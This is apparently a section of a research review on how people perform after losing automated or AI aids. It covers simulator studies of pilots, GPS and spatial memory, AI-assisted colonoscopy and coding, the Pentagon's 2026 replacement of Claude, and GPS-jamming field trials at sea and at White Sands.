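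Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily, but total flying hours had no significant effect on how well pilots flew. After allowing for total hours, the correlation between recent practice and variation in speed was −0.44, so practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences in how steadily pilots held their speed. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures of flight path and control movement, and some of the weaker correlations may be due to chance.

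Casner and colleagues found no such link with recent practice. Both results can be right, because Casner's team counted only errors of more than 10 knots among 16 pilots, whereas Ebbatson recorded all variation in speed among a much larger group. A pilot's speed control may become less steady long before it produces an error that large.

Ebbatson expected a stronger effect in long-haul pilots, who land much less often. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from a major European airline. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous month and the first officers 16.6. The airline scheduled nearly all of them to take part as work, because the researchers thought skilled pilots would be more likely to volunteer.

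Late in a simulated flight, a scripted fault disabled the autopilot, and the pilots had to land on raw data. Seven of the 27 captains (26%) and two of the 30 first officers (7%) exceeded licence-test limits. The captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice that of the first officers. But the captains were on average 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their recent simulator sessions had focused on decision-making, while the first officers had practised hand-flying.

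Haslbeck and Hoermann separated some of these explanations in a larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016). They tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted performance best, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a better predictor than total experience or time since flight school.

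Neither study can show how much of the difference comes from automation. Long-haul pilots spend more time watching an autopilot than short-haul pilots do, but they also make far fewer flights. They might be just as rusty if they flew every long cruise by hand and still landed only three times a month.

Veillette's 1995 simulator study, which Haslbeck and colleagues describe, comes closest to providing an unaided baseline. It compared airline pilots used to automated cockpits with pilots used to conventional ones. When both groups flew by hand, those used to automation strayed significantly further from the ideal path. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported that 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

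These studies limit what a commander can conclude from Casner's result. Experienced pilots who have recently flown by hand will probably still be good at it. That assumption is less safe for pilots who land three times a month, even if they have 15,000 hours of experience.

### Planning flights with a slide rule

Casner's team could not show that their pilots had ever navigated better. *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018) instead tested the same people before and after they used an aid. Volz taught 59 undergraduates who had never planned a flight to do so with an E6-B, a circular slide rule for working out headings, fuel and flying time. Each had to get a perfect score on a practice test before starting.

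The students then came in every two weeks for five visits and answered six questions each time. One group always used the slide rule, a second switched between the slide rule and a tablet version, and a third used the tablet on every visit except the first and last. Forty-six students finished, with 12 to 18 in each group. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 |
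|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule every time | 73 | 53 | 53 | 54 | 50 |
| Alternating | 75 | 90 (tablet) | 45 | 95 (tablet) | 47 |
| Tablet in between | 78 | 95 (tablet) | 97 (tablet) | 97 (tablet) | 37 |

Students using the tablet answered nearly every question correctly. When the third group returned to the slide rule after eight weeks, they got about two of six questions right, while students who had used the slide rule throughout got three. Among those who finished, scores fell by an average of 40 percentage points in the third group and 20 in the slide-rule group. The difference between these declines was significant, but the difference in final scores was not. On the last visit, the third group also found the work harder and took about ten minutes, compared with about seven for the slide-rule group.

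Volz concluded that using the tablet did not count as practice for the slide rule. On their second attempt with the slide rule, students scored 53% after two weeks away from it, 45% after four weeks and 37% after eight. These results fit Volz's conclusion, but they do not show that the tablet did any harm. Scores might have fallen in the same way if the students had used neither device between attempts, and Volz had no such group for comparison.

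The slide-rule group's results also suggest that the students had never learned the task well. Their scores dropped by 20 points within two weeks and never recovered, despite regular practice. Volz deliberately gave no feedback after each visit, so students could repeat the same mistake five times without knowing it. The drop may be more typical of beginners than of navigators with years of experience.

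### How much of the task the aid does

People can also do badly when an aid fails after only a few hours of use, too soon for them to have forgotten much. Laboratory researchers have studied whether this depends on how much of the task the aid does. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked people to run a simulated life-support system and deal with its faults. One aid diagnosed the fault, a second also recommended repairs, and a third also carried them out.

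People did better with an aid than by hand, and the size of the benefit depended on how much the aid did. When the researchers took the aids away, people who had used the most automated one had trouble returning to manual work. With all three aids, some people accepted a wrong diagnosis without fully checking it, or looked at the information that contradicted it but failed to take it in.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They used a scheme that divides a task into the stages of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises as an aid takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage. An air defence system, for example, might highlight aircraft, estimate which are hostile, recommend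 which to shoot at, or fire by itself.

When the automation worked, people performed better with more of it and, less consistently, had a lighter workload. When it failed, people who had been using more automation did worse and tended to know less about the state of the system. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. These problems were most likely to appear when an aid went from analysing information to choosing an action. A likely reason is that people can accept a recommendation without keeping the situation in mind, but have to keep it in mind when they receive only an analysis and must make the decision themselves.

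That boundary would be useful to anyone designing automated aids for the military. An air-defence system that estimates which aircraft are hostile should leave its crew better prepared for a failure than one that recommends which aircraft to shoot at. But the crew would be somewhat slower and less accurate while the system is working.

However, the evidence for exactly where the boundary lies is fairly thin. The meta-analysis combined significance levels, so it shows that people do worse when automation fails, but not how much worse. In the 2012 experiment, the trouble with returning to manual work appeared one stage later, when the aid carried out the repairs as well as recommending them.

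The effect may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The disagreement matters for military crews because they resemble plant operators more than laboratory volunteers. Both groups have procedures, colleagues and other sources of information, any of which might reduce the effects of a failure.

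### Drivers who rely on GPS

None of these laboratory tasks lasted long enough to show how years of relying on an aid affect navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, studied 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. They interviewed the drivers to estimate each one's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested them in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees.

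In one maze, the drivers learned which paths led to hidden objects, then saw the paths in new pairings. Drivers who had learned where an object lay in relation to the landmarks could still find it, while those who had memorised which way to turn tended to choose the wrong path. In the other maze, drivers also drew a map from memory and reported which landmarks they had noticed.

Drivers with more GPS experience relied less on the layout of the landmarks, noticed fewer of them and drew poorer maps. The correlations were weak, at 0.20 to 0.26 in size, so GPS experience accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation between drivers. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 measures of navigation, and nine of the 33 correlations were significant. Resampling the data does not by itself correct for running that many tests, though they argued that their resampling method does.

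About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back for an unplanned follow-up, and 13 drivers came. Those who had used GPS most since the first tests had declined more on some of them. The correlation between GPS use and the change in their map drawing was −0.52. For a test of correcting earlier mistakes in the rearranged maze, it was −0.68, with plausible values from −0.91 to −0.10. With 13 people, one or two unusual drivers could change the result considerably.

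Dahmani and Bohbot concluded that GPS use had caused the decline. They rejected the alternative, that people who are bad at finding their way use GPS more, because drivers who used GPS for more hours did not rate their sense of direction as worse. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. They had no significant link with any result in the second maze, and in the first maze drivers who rated themselves highly did worse on some measures. A driver could be getting worse at navigation, and using GPS more as a result, without noticing.

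Later research has not settled whether dependence on GPS causes navigation problems or results from them. According to *How is GPS used?*, several studies have linked this dependence to a poorer self-reported sense of direction and more anxiety about finding the way. Poor navigators turning to GPS would explain this, but years of relying on it could also make people anxious. An experiment could separate the two explanations by assigning some new drivers to use GPS and others to use maps, then testing both groups a few years later.

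Even a clear answer would not apply directly to a ship or an infantry patrol. The mazes tested how people learn an unfamiliar place from its landmarks. A navigator who loses GPS at sea may have no landmarks, and depends on plotting, timing and instruments.

### What changes for a military crew

The pilots in Casner's and Ebbatson's studies were volunteers, so they probably performed better than an average crew would. Ebbatson's pilots had also just spent hours in the simulator for their licence check, so they were unusually well practised. A squadron would get a more representative result by scheduling crews for the test, as Haslbeck did, instead of asking for volunteers.

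Ebbatson told the pilots beforehand that the automation would be off, and Volz's students knew which tool they would be using, so neither study tested the first two steps of reversion, noticing and deciding. Casner's lagging altimeter came closer to spoofing, because it gave a wrong reading without an alarm. All 16 pilots noticed it, but people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. The pilots also had a correct altimeter elsewhere in the cockpit, while a spoofed crew may have no correct display to check against.

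Nobody in these experiments faced an enemy either. An attacker can choose to jam GPS when the crew is busiest, and may disrupt its radios at the same time. But Casner's simulator was harder than real life in one respect, because the second pilot was working with the researchers and carried out routine tasks on request without pointing out mistakes. A real crew would probably have caught some of the errors Casner counted.

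The largest difference may be in how people first learned the job. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots mastered hand-flying early and could be invalid if this training is cut at all. Airline pilots also take regular tests, and those in Haslbeck's study had four simulator sessions a year. Crews who learned with the aid from the start may have had neither the early training nor the tests. Armed forces could start to fill this gap by testing crews without the aid when they qualify and keeping the scores as a baseline for later tests.

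## Studies of people who lose an AI aid

The findings about pilots may not apply to people who use AI aids. An autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote, while an AI aid can take over work that people normally learn through long experience, such as spotting a small growth in a video image or writing a program. The pooled retention experiments found larger losses on mental tasks than on physical ones, which suggests that these skills could fade faster than hand-flying. But a doctor with an AI aid still watches the whole video, and that may be enough practice to keep the skill.

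Researchers have begun to test this by taking AI aids away from doctors, students, programmers and paid volunteers. Some already had the skill when they started using the aid, while others first encountered the task and the aid on the same day. An experienced doctor who does worse without the aid than before ever using it has probably lost some skill, but a programmer who learned a new tool with a chatbot and does badly without it may never have developed the skill.

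### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. An AI aid analyses the camera's video and marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced such an aid in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the aid switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the aid arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures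 at each centre after the aid arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

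Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and their 648 in three months was not far below the earlier 795. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on such an aid become less motivated, focused and responsible when deciding without it. They point to an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when an AI aid was running. If doctors keep this narrower gaze when working without the aid, they could miss growths they can still recognise.

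But the study may not have measured an effect of AI. Doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without the aid, so other changes that winter could have lowered the rate. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried because of the extra work, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

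The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered the detection rate because adenomas are much more common in older people. The share of men rose, which should have raised it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both age and sex, but they adjusted for age only crudely, by separating patients under 60 from the rest. They also did not know why doctors had ordered the procedure for more than a third of the patients.

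Doctors using the aid found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found by themselves before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided doctors whose performance it had already made worse. Patients in the second period may equally have had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection rates both with and without the aid. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those initial rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

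Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings. The Polish result has still been influential, partly because there are few comparable studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence of doctors losing skill this way and found only this study.

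### The Norwegian follow-up

In the trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies. (Mori had also worked on the Polish study.) Each doctor worked without an AI aid, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure needs no laboratory result but depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

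The two studies in the table use different measures, so figures are mainly worth comparing within a row. In the Polish row, the last two figures come from the same three months.

| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | Without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

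Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the aid. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than at the start, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. A fall as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible.

Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may wear off once the aid has gone. That would be reassuring for a headquarters that loses its software for six months, but less so for a crew whose receiver works in the morning and fails under jamming in the afternoon, because the crew, like the Polish doctors, would still be using its aid between periods without it.

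There are also more mundane explanations. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the aid than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and been unlikely to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but they were also gaining experience for well over a year, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The design also averages each doctor's results over a whole phase, often about 100 procedures, which could hide a bad first week without the aid, much as a poor first attempt is hidden in many retention experiments.

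Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline after the aid arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it "a reassuring signal", although three years of ordinary experience could account for the improvement.

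### Programmers and students who never learned the task

The evidence is more consistent for people who use AI while they are still learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could ask a chatbot that was able to write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

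The programmers who had used the chatbot scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap. On average they had not finished the tasks significantly faster, because some spent many minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that anyone supervising an AI aid needs in order to notice when the aid is wrong. Programmers without the chatbot had run into more errors and probably learned by fixing them.

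Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the chatbot. Four programmers had it write everything and averaged 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves; they averaged 65% and took only two and a half minutes longer. However, the programmers chose their own approach and the groups were tiny, so the seven may have been keener to learn.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings only reduced this to about 25%. They switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. A headquarters that wants to measure how well its own staff work without AI may need to be just as strict.

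*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better at mathematics while practising, but once everyone worked alone, they did worse than students who had never had it. A version that acted more like a tutor avoided much of the harm, according to the summary in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). These students were still learning the material, so the chatbot probably kept them from acquiring a skill rather than eroding one they already had.

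People can also learn less about the specific work they do with an AI aid. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had written a program without AI could accurately recall a line of it straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. At a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The students without AI spent an average of 24 minutes on the tasks and those with AI spent 16, which may explain part of the difference.

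In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 students to build a small web game. Some had an AI agent that edited their code directly, while the rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent built better games but understood their own code much less well. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better because they started from a game that worked, but among students whose games were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

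A staff officer who loses an AI aid halfway through planning an operation would be in much the same position. The draft might be better than anything the officer would have written alone, but the officer would find it harder to change when the enemy did something unexpected.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

The largest randomized experiments on losing a chatbot used tasks that most adults already know how to do. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Half worked alone throughout, while the others had a sidebar chatbot with access to the answers and lost it without warning before the last three questions. The table shows the results on those three questions.

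| Experiment | Correct: always alone | Correct: chatbot removed | Skipped: always alone | Skipped: chatbot removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second version | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The people who had lost the chatbot got fewer answers right in all three experiments. The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that check by copying from the chatbot. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipped questions was no longer statistically significant.

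Ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so this is not skill decay. Those who worked alone may have done better partly because they had warmed up by solving similar problems. Liu and colleagues put more weight on persistence. They suggest that after getting instant answers, people find ordinary effort harder to bear and give up sooner. In the second version, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% right afterwards, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Here too, the participants had chosen how to use the chatbot.

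The participants had little reason to try hard, since their pay did not depend on their answers. A crew in danger is unlikely to skip a task as participants could skip a question. But a crew might well have to take over without having done any of that day's work by hand, so the part of the result that comes from starting without practice could apply to crews too. Liu and colleagues tested people only in the minutes after the chatbot was removed, so they could not tell whether the effect lasts for an hour or a month, or whether it builds up over years of use.

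### When the loss does no harm

Some people perform no worse after losing an AI aid than they did before they had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that Karny and colleagues (2024) found an aid improved people's results while they had it but neither helped nor harmed them afterwards. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without a technical background, who could do data science with AI but not after losing it. The consultants gained no lasting skill from the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to an exoskeleton, but they lost none either.

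A few people even improve after using an AI aid. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied call-centre workers whose aid suggested replies to customers. When the system went down, the workers were still faster than they had been before getting it, presumably because they had learned good answers from the suggestions. Unlike the people in the fraction experiments, they had also kept doing most of the job while using the aid, because they still had to talk to the customer and decide whether to use each suggestion.

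A commander who sees only work that people did with AI may misjudge how well they would do without it. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem, with or without an AI aid. People with more education outscored those with less by 0.55 standard deviations without the aid and by 0.14 with it. But education still affected how well people worked alone afterwards. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people's scores with AI also overestimated how well they did later without it. Two staff officers may therefore produce equally good plans with an AI aid even though only one of them could write a plan alone.

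### The Pentagon withdraws Claude

The US military lost an AI aid on a much larger scale in 2026. For a time, Claude was the only AI model that the Pentagon allowed on its classified networks. It ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which military staffs use to analyse intelligence and select targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) recount in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used the two together to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

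A few weeks before that war, the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on the model. In January, after the American raid on Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, began to worry that the software might refuse to work in the next one. He later described a "whoa moment" among the leadership (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). Anthropic would not allow its model to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

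On 3 March (February in some accounts), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. The order gave the Pentagon and its contractors six months to stop using the company's products. Some staff delayed the switch because they thought the alternatives were worse or expected the two sides to settle. One official told Reuters that people were now doing by hand some tasks Claude had done, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel.

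Replacing the model was slow because Maven relied on prompts and automated sequences of tasks that developers had built with Claude, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software. A contractor's chief executive told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

The Pentagon moved faster than that. In May it raised the number of AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". The Pentagon missed its deadline, but the BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude, according to the South Korean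 news site iNews24 (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

The episode is good evidence of dependence, because a determined customer with an enormous budget needed about seven months to remove one supplier's model. It is poor evidence about skill, since most staff switched to another AI aid and never had to work without one. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, but he had championed the change and was not a neutral judge of it. The move to Excel is the closest example of manual reversion, and the only source for it is one unnamed official. Nobody has published how long those searches took, how many mistakes the staff made, or how they compared with analysts who had never used Claude.

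The Pentagon could have tested this fairly easily. Its offices gave up Claude at different times, so in any given month some analysts still had it while others had just lost it. It could have given both groups the same dataset and questions, along with a third group that had always worked by hand. The results would have shown how well analysts performed after returning to manual work, with the third group as an unaided baseline.

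Staff may also be getting less practice than they did a year ago. One official told Vincent that subordinates must run every piece of work through AI at least once before submitting it. The rule is meant to make people learn a new tool, which is reasonable, but those who follow it never finish a product entirely by themselves.

### How a fallback disappears

The staff who went back to Excel could do so because it was still on their computers, but much of the older military software may no longer be installed. The Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military once used to analyse data. The platform now also handles logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a profile of the AI chief's plans for it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*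 (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October.

Each of those older systems was a possible fallback for the new one. While both are running, a unit that loses the new system can return to the old one the same day. But users gradually move to the better tool, and their skill with the older one starts to fade. The military then stops renewing the old system's licences and supplying its data, to avoid paying for two systems that do the same job. Once the old system is off, new arrivals cannot learn it from the manuals alone, and refresher training cannot help existing users because they have nothing to practise on.

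Every step in that sequence saves money, and none on its own looks like a decision to give up the fallback. An A-10 carries its cables and pulleys on every flight, even though most pilots never need them. Backup software adds no weight, but somebody has to keep paying for it, securing it and supplying it with current data. If the military later wants an old system back, that system may have to go through the same certification process as a new one.

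Having more AI suppliers protects Maven's users against losing any one model, as happened in 2026, but it would not help a headquarters that lost its connection to Maven. The staff would lose all the models at once, along with the functions of the six, eight or ten systems that Maven replaced. They would have to work with whatever was still on their own computers or on paper.

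## Field trials with the aid jammed or switched off

Simulators and online experiments leave out much of what a crew faces when an aid fails, including the other equipment that fails with it. Field trials take the aid away from people in real ships, vehicles and aircraft. Most published trials concern satellite navigation, which testers can jam from a distance, as an enemy would. Researchers have learned far more from these trials about receivers than about the people who use them.

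### A buoy tender off Flamborough Head

The General Lighthouse Authorities look after the lighthouses, buoys and radio beacons around Britain and Ireland. In April 2008 they had GPS jammed around one of their ships, the *Pole Star*, which lays and services buoys. *GPS Jamming and the Impact on Maritime Navigation* (Grant, Williams and colleagues, 2009) describes the trial, which took two days at sea and one on land. The British defence ministry's research laboratory put a fairly low-powered jammer on Flamborough Head, on England's east coast. The ship sailed back and forth along a line through the jammed area, going far enough beyond it at each end for its receivers to recover. It also sailed the line with the jammer off, for comparison.

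As the *Pole Star* entered the jammed area, alarms sounded on the bridge over about ten minutes. Some came from the satellite receivers and from AIS, the radio system that broadcasts a ship's position to others nearby. Others came from the system that holds the ship in place while it lays a buoy, the system that calibrates its gyrocompass, and the radio that sends its position with a distress call. The crew recognised and silenced each alarm, but they had been expecting alarms. An unprepared crew might have spent those ten minutes looking for five separate faults.

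The crew normally used an electronic chart to see where they were. When it froze, some of them kept trying to use it and became so frustrated that somebody switched the screen off.

They steered by radar instead, with a technique called parallel indexing. The navigator picks a fixed object that shows up well on radar, such as a headland, and works out the distance at which the ship should pass it. The navigator then draws a line on the screen at that distance, parallel to the planned course, and steers so that the object's echo stays on the line. This shows whether the ship has drifted sideways but not how far along the route it has travelled. The technique was good enough for following the course but not for placing a buoy.

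### Wrong positions at the edge of the jamming

As the ship entered and left the jammed area, two ordinary marine receivers installed for the trial gave false positions and marked them as valid. One of these positions was on land, 22 km west of the ship. The highest speed they reported was over 5,000 knots. A more expensive surveying receiver gave no position during the interference, which is safer than giving a false one.

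The lighthouse authorities' researchers explained the pattern in a follow-up article written in 2010 for Port Technology International. A receiver works normally when the jamming is much weaker than the satellite signals and loses its position when the jamming is much stronger. When the two are about equal, the receiver may report a false position. A ship approaching a jammer therefore passes through a zone of false positions before its receiver stops reporting a position at all. On the *Pole Star*, the errors were worse when the ship's structure stood between the jammer and the antennas, probably because this partial shielding kept the two signals close to equal for longer.

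Jamming can therefore mislead a crew much as spoofing does, at least for a while. Some of the false readings were obviously wrong, such as those showing the ship crossing Yorkshire at 5,000 knots, but others were only slightly wrong and came with believable speeds, and these could lead a ship off course. Grant and colleagues also warned that where the autopilot follows the planned route by itself, a false position might change the ship's course without anyone on the bridge being told.

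The jamming affected other ships too. A passing vessel, the *Dutch Progress*, appeared inland on the coastguard's display. The *Pole Star*'s radar showed another ship in one place while that ship's AIS signal put it elsewhere. At a second set of trials off Newcastle in 2009, the AIS on the tender *Galatea* stopped reporting a position instead of sending a false one. That is better, but people watching a traffic display may then mistake a ship's last known position for its current one.

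### How well the crew really did

The *Pole Star*'s crew stayed safe, but it helped a lot that the researchers had briefed them fully and that they had set up the radar before reaching the jammed area. They did not have to notice the failure or decide whether to stop trusting GPS, and they had already done much of the work of taking over. Grant and colleagues doubted that an unwarned crew would have switched to radar as promptly, particularly at night with one officer on the bridge, or while docking in poor visibility.

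The trial could have measured how accurately the crew steered. The ship carried a receiver for eLoran, a navigation system that uses radio transmitters on land. The jamming did not affect the receiver, which recorded the ship's track with and without jamming and was accurate to within about 8 metres 95% of the time. Grant and colleagues mention that the track under jamming had a slight wave in it, because radar steering is less precise than GPS, but they do not give the wave's size. The average distance from the planned line, with the jammer on and off, would have been a rare public figure for how well a crew performs after returning to manual control.

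Measuring the crew was only one of the trial's several aims. The authorities had already invested in a 15-year contract for eLoran, and the paper concludes that the trial confirmed their strategy. This may be why the paper has much more detail about receivers than about steering, but it is no reason to doubt the alarms or the false positions.

### Open-air jamming at White Sands

American forces run much larger trials at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Air Force's 746th Test Squadron, which tests navigation equipment, has held jamming events there since 2004, first as JAMFEST and more recently as NAVFEST. Inside GNSS's *746th Test Squadron Spins Up Jamfest ‘09* (2009) listed training people to work without GPS as one reason to take part.

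The 2024 event had eight nights of jamming over two weeks, according to Inside GNSS's *NAVFEST*. Companies, American government organisations and foreign countries brought equipment, and one manufacturer drove about 25 receivers around in one vehicle. A network of ground transmitters that can work without GPS helped record the equipment's true positions, so participants could tell which receivers were wrong.

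Outdoor tests can expose problems that a laboratory would miss, such as a badly aligned sensor or the effects of heat and vibration. A simulator reproduces only the attacks its users thought of. But the companies in the *NAVFEST* article had come to improve their products, and none described measuring a crew's performance.

The US Army's events at White Sands involve soldiers more directly. At the first, described in the U.S. Army's *APNT CFT Hosts First Annual Assessment Exercise* (2019), a soldier drove a Stryker armoured vehicle through the desert at three in the morning, reporting each checkpoint by radio. Another soldier followed a route on foot 15 km away, and a third called for artillery fire. Evaluators could easily score these tasks by how far a soldier strayed from the route, or how far the reported target was from the real one.

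The Army has since expanded the event. The 2026 version, called DIESEL, began in February with over 1,000 participants and more than 100 technologies, according to Miller's (2026) report for the Army, *DIESEL Team advances Technical, Operational experimentation*. Miller gives no figures for how well the soldiers did when their equipment failed. The Army does collect soldiers' opinions, which *Army teams operationalize warfighting systems in Western corridor experiment* (Winkler, 2025) calls critical to its modernisation. Opinions can help identify a badly placed button, but they are a poor way to find out who got lost, because a soldier who trusted a false position may never have realised it was false.

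In an earlier test at White Sands, eighteen soldiers ran night missions with degraded GPS, which was new to one of their platoon leaders (Truax, in *3CR Soldiers test new system to help navigate without GPS*). The soldiers were trying out a jam-resistant navigation system, so even this test compared aids with each other and did not show how the platoon would have managed with a map and compass.

### Why civil flights limit the jamming

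Jamming signals spread beyond the test range. Ruiz, Padilla and Stewart explain in *Direct Injection* that their own unit, the 746th Test Squadron, must model where a signal will reach and get approval from bodies such as the FAA and US Strategic Command before broadcasting it. This preparation takes at least three months. Near busy air routes, the authorities may limit the jammer's power or forbid its use. Aircraft in the test may also have to fly unrealistic routes to stay inside the approved area.

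A similar event at Edwards Air Force Base in California involved more than 20 aircraft and took place at night to avoid disrupting civil flights and emergency services. Several customers shared the cost because jamming tests are often too expensive and infrequent for a single customer, according to the base's *DT NAVFEST tests Air Force systems in GPS-denied environment*. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) wants the ranges to have more airspace and more kinds of jammer, according to its *Test and Evaluation Resources*.

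The authorities have good reason to be careful. AVweb's *GPS Jamming Tests Frustrate Pilots, Controllers* describes a business jet that made a wrong turn during jamming and ended up in the restricted airspace over White Sands. AOPA's *GPS, ADS-B may be unavailable in Southeast during interference tests* reports other cases in which pilots declared emergencies but the jamming continued, because air traffic controllers did not realise that it was the cause. AOPA, which represents private pilots, advises anyone in danger to say "stop buzzer". The call asks the military to switch off the jammer, which can ruin an expensive test.

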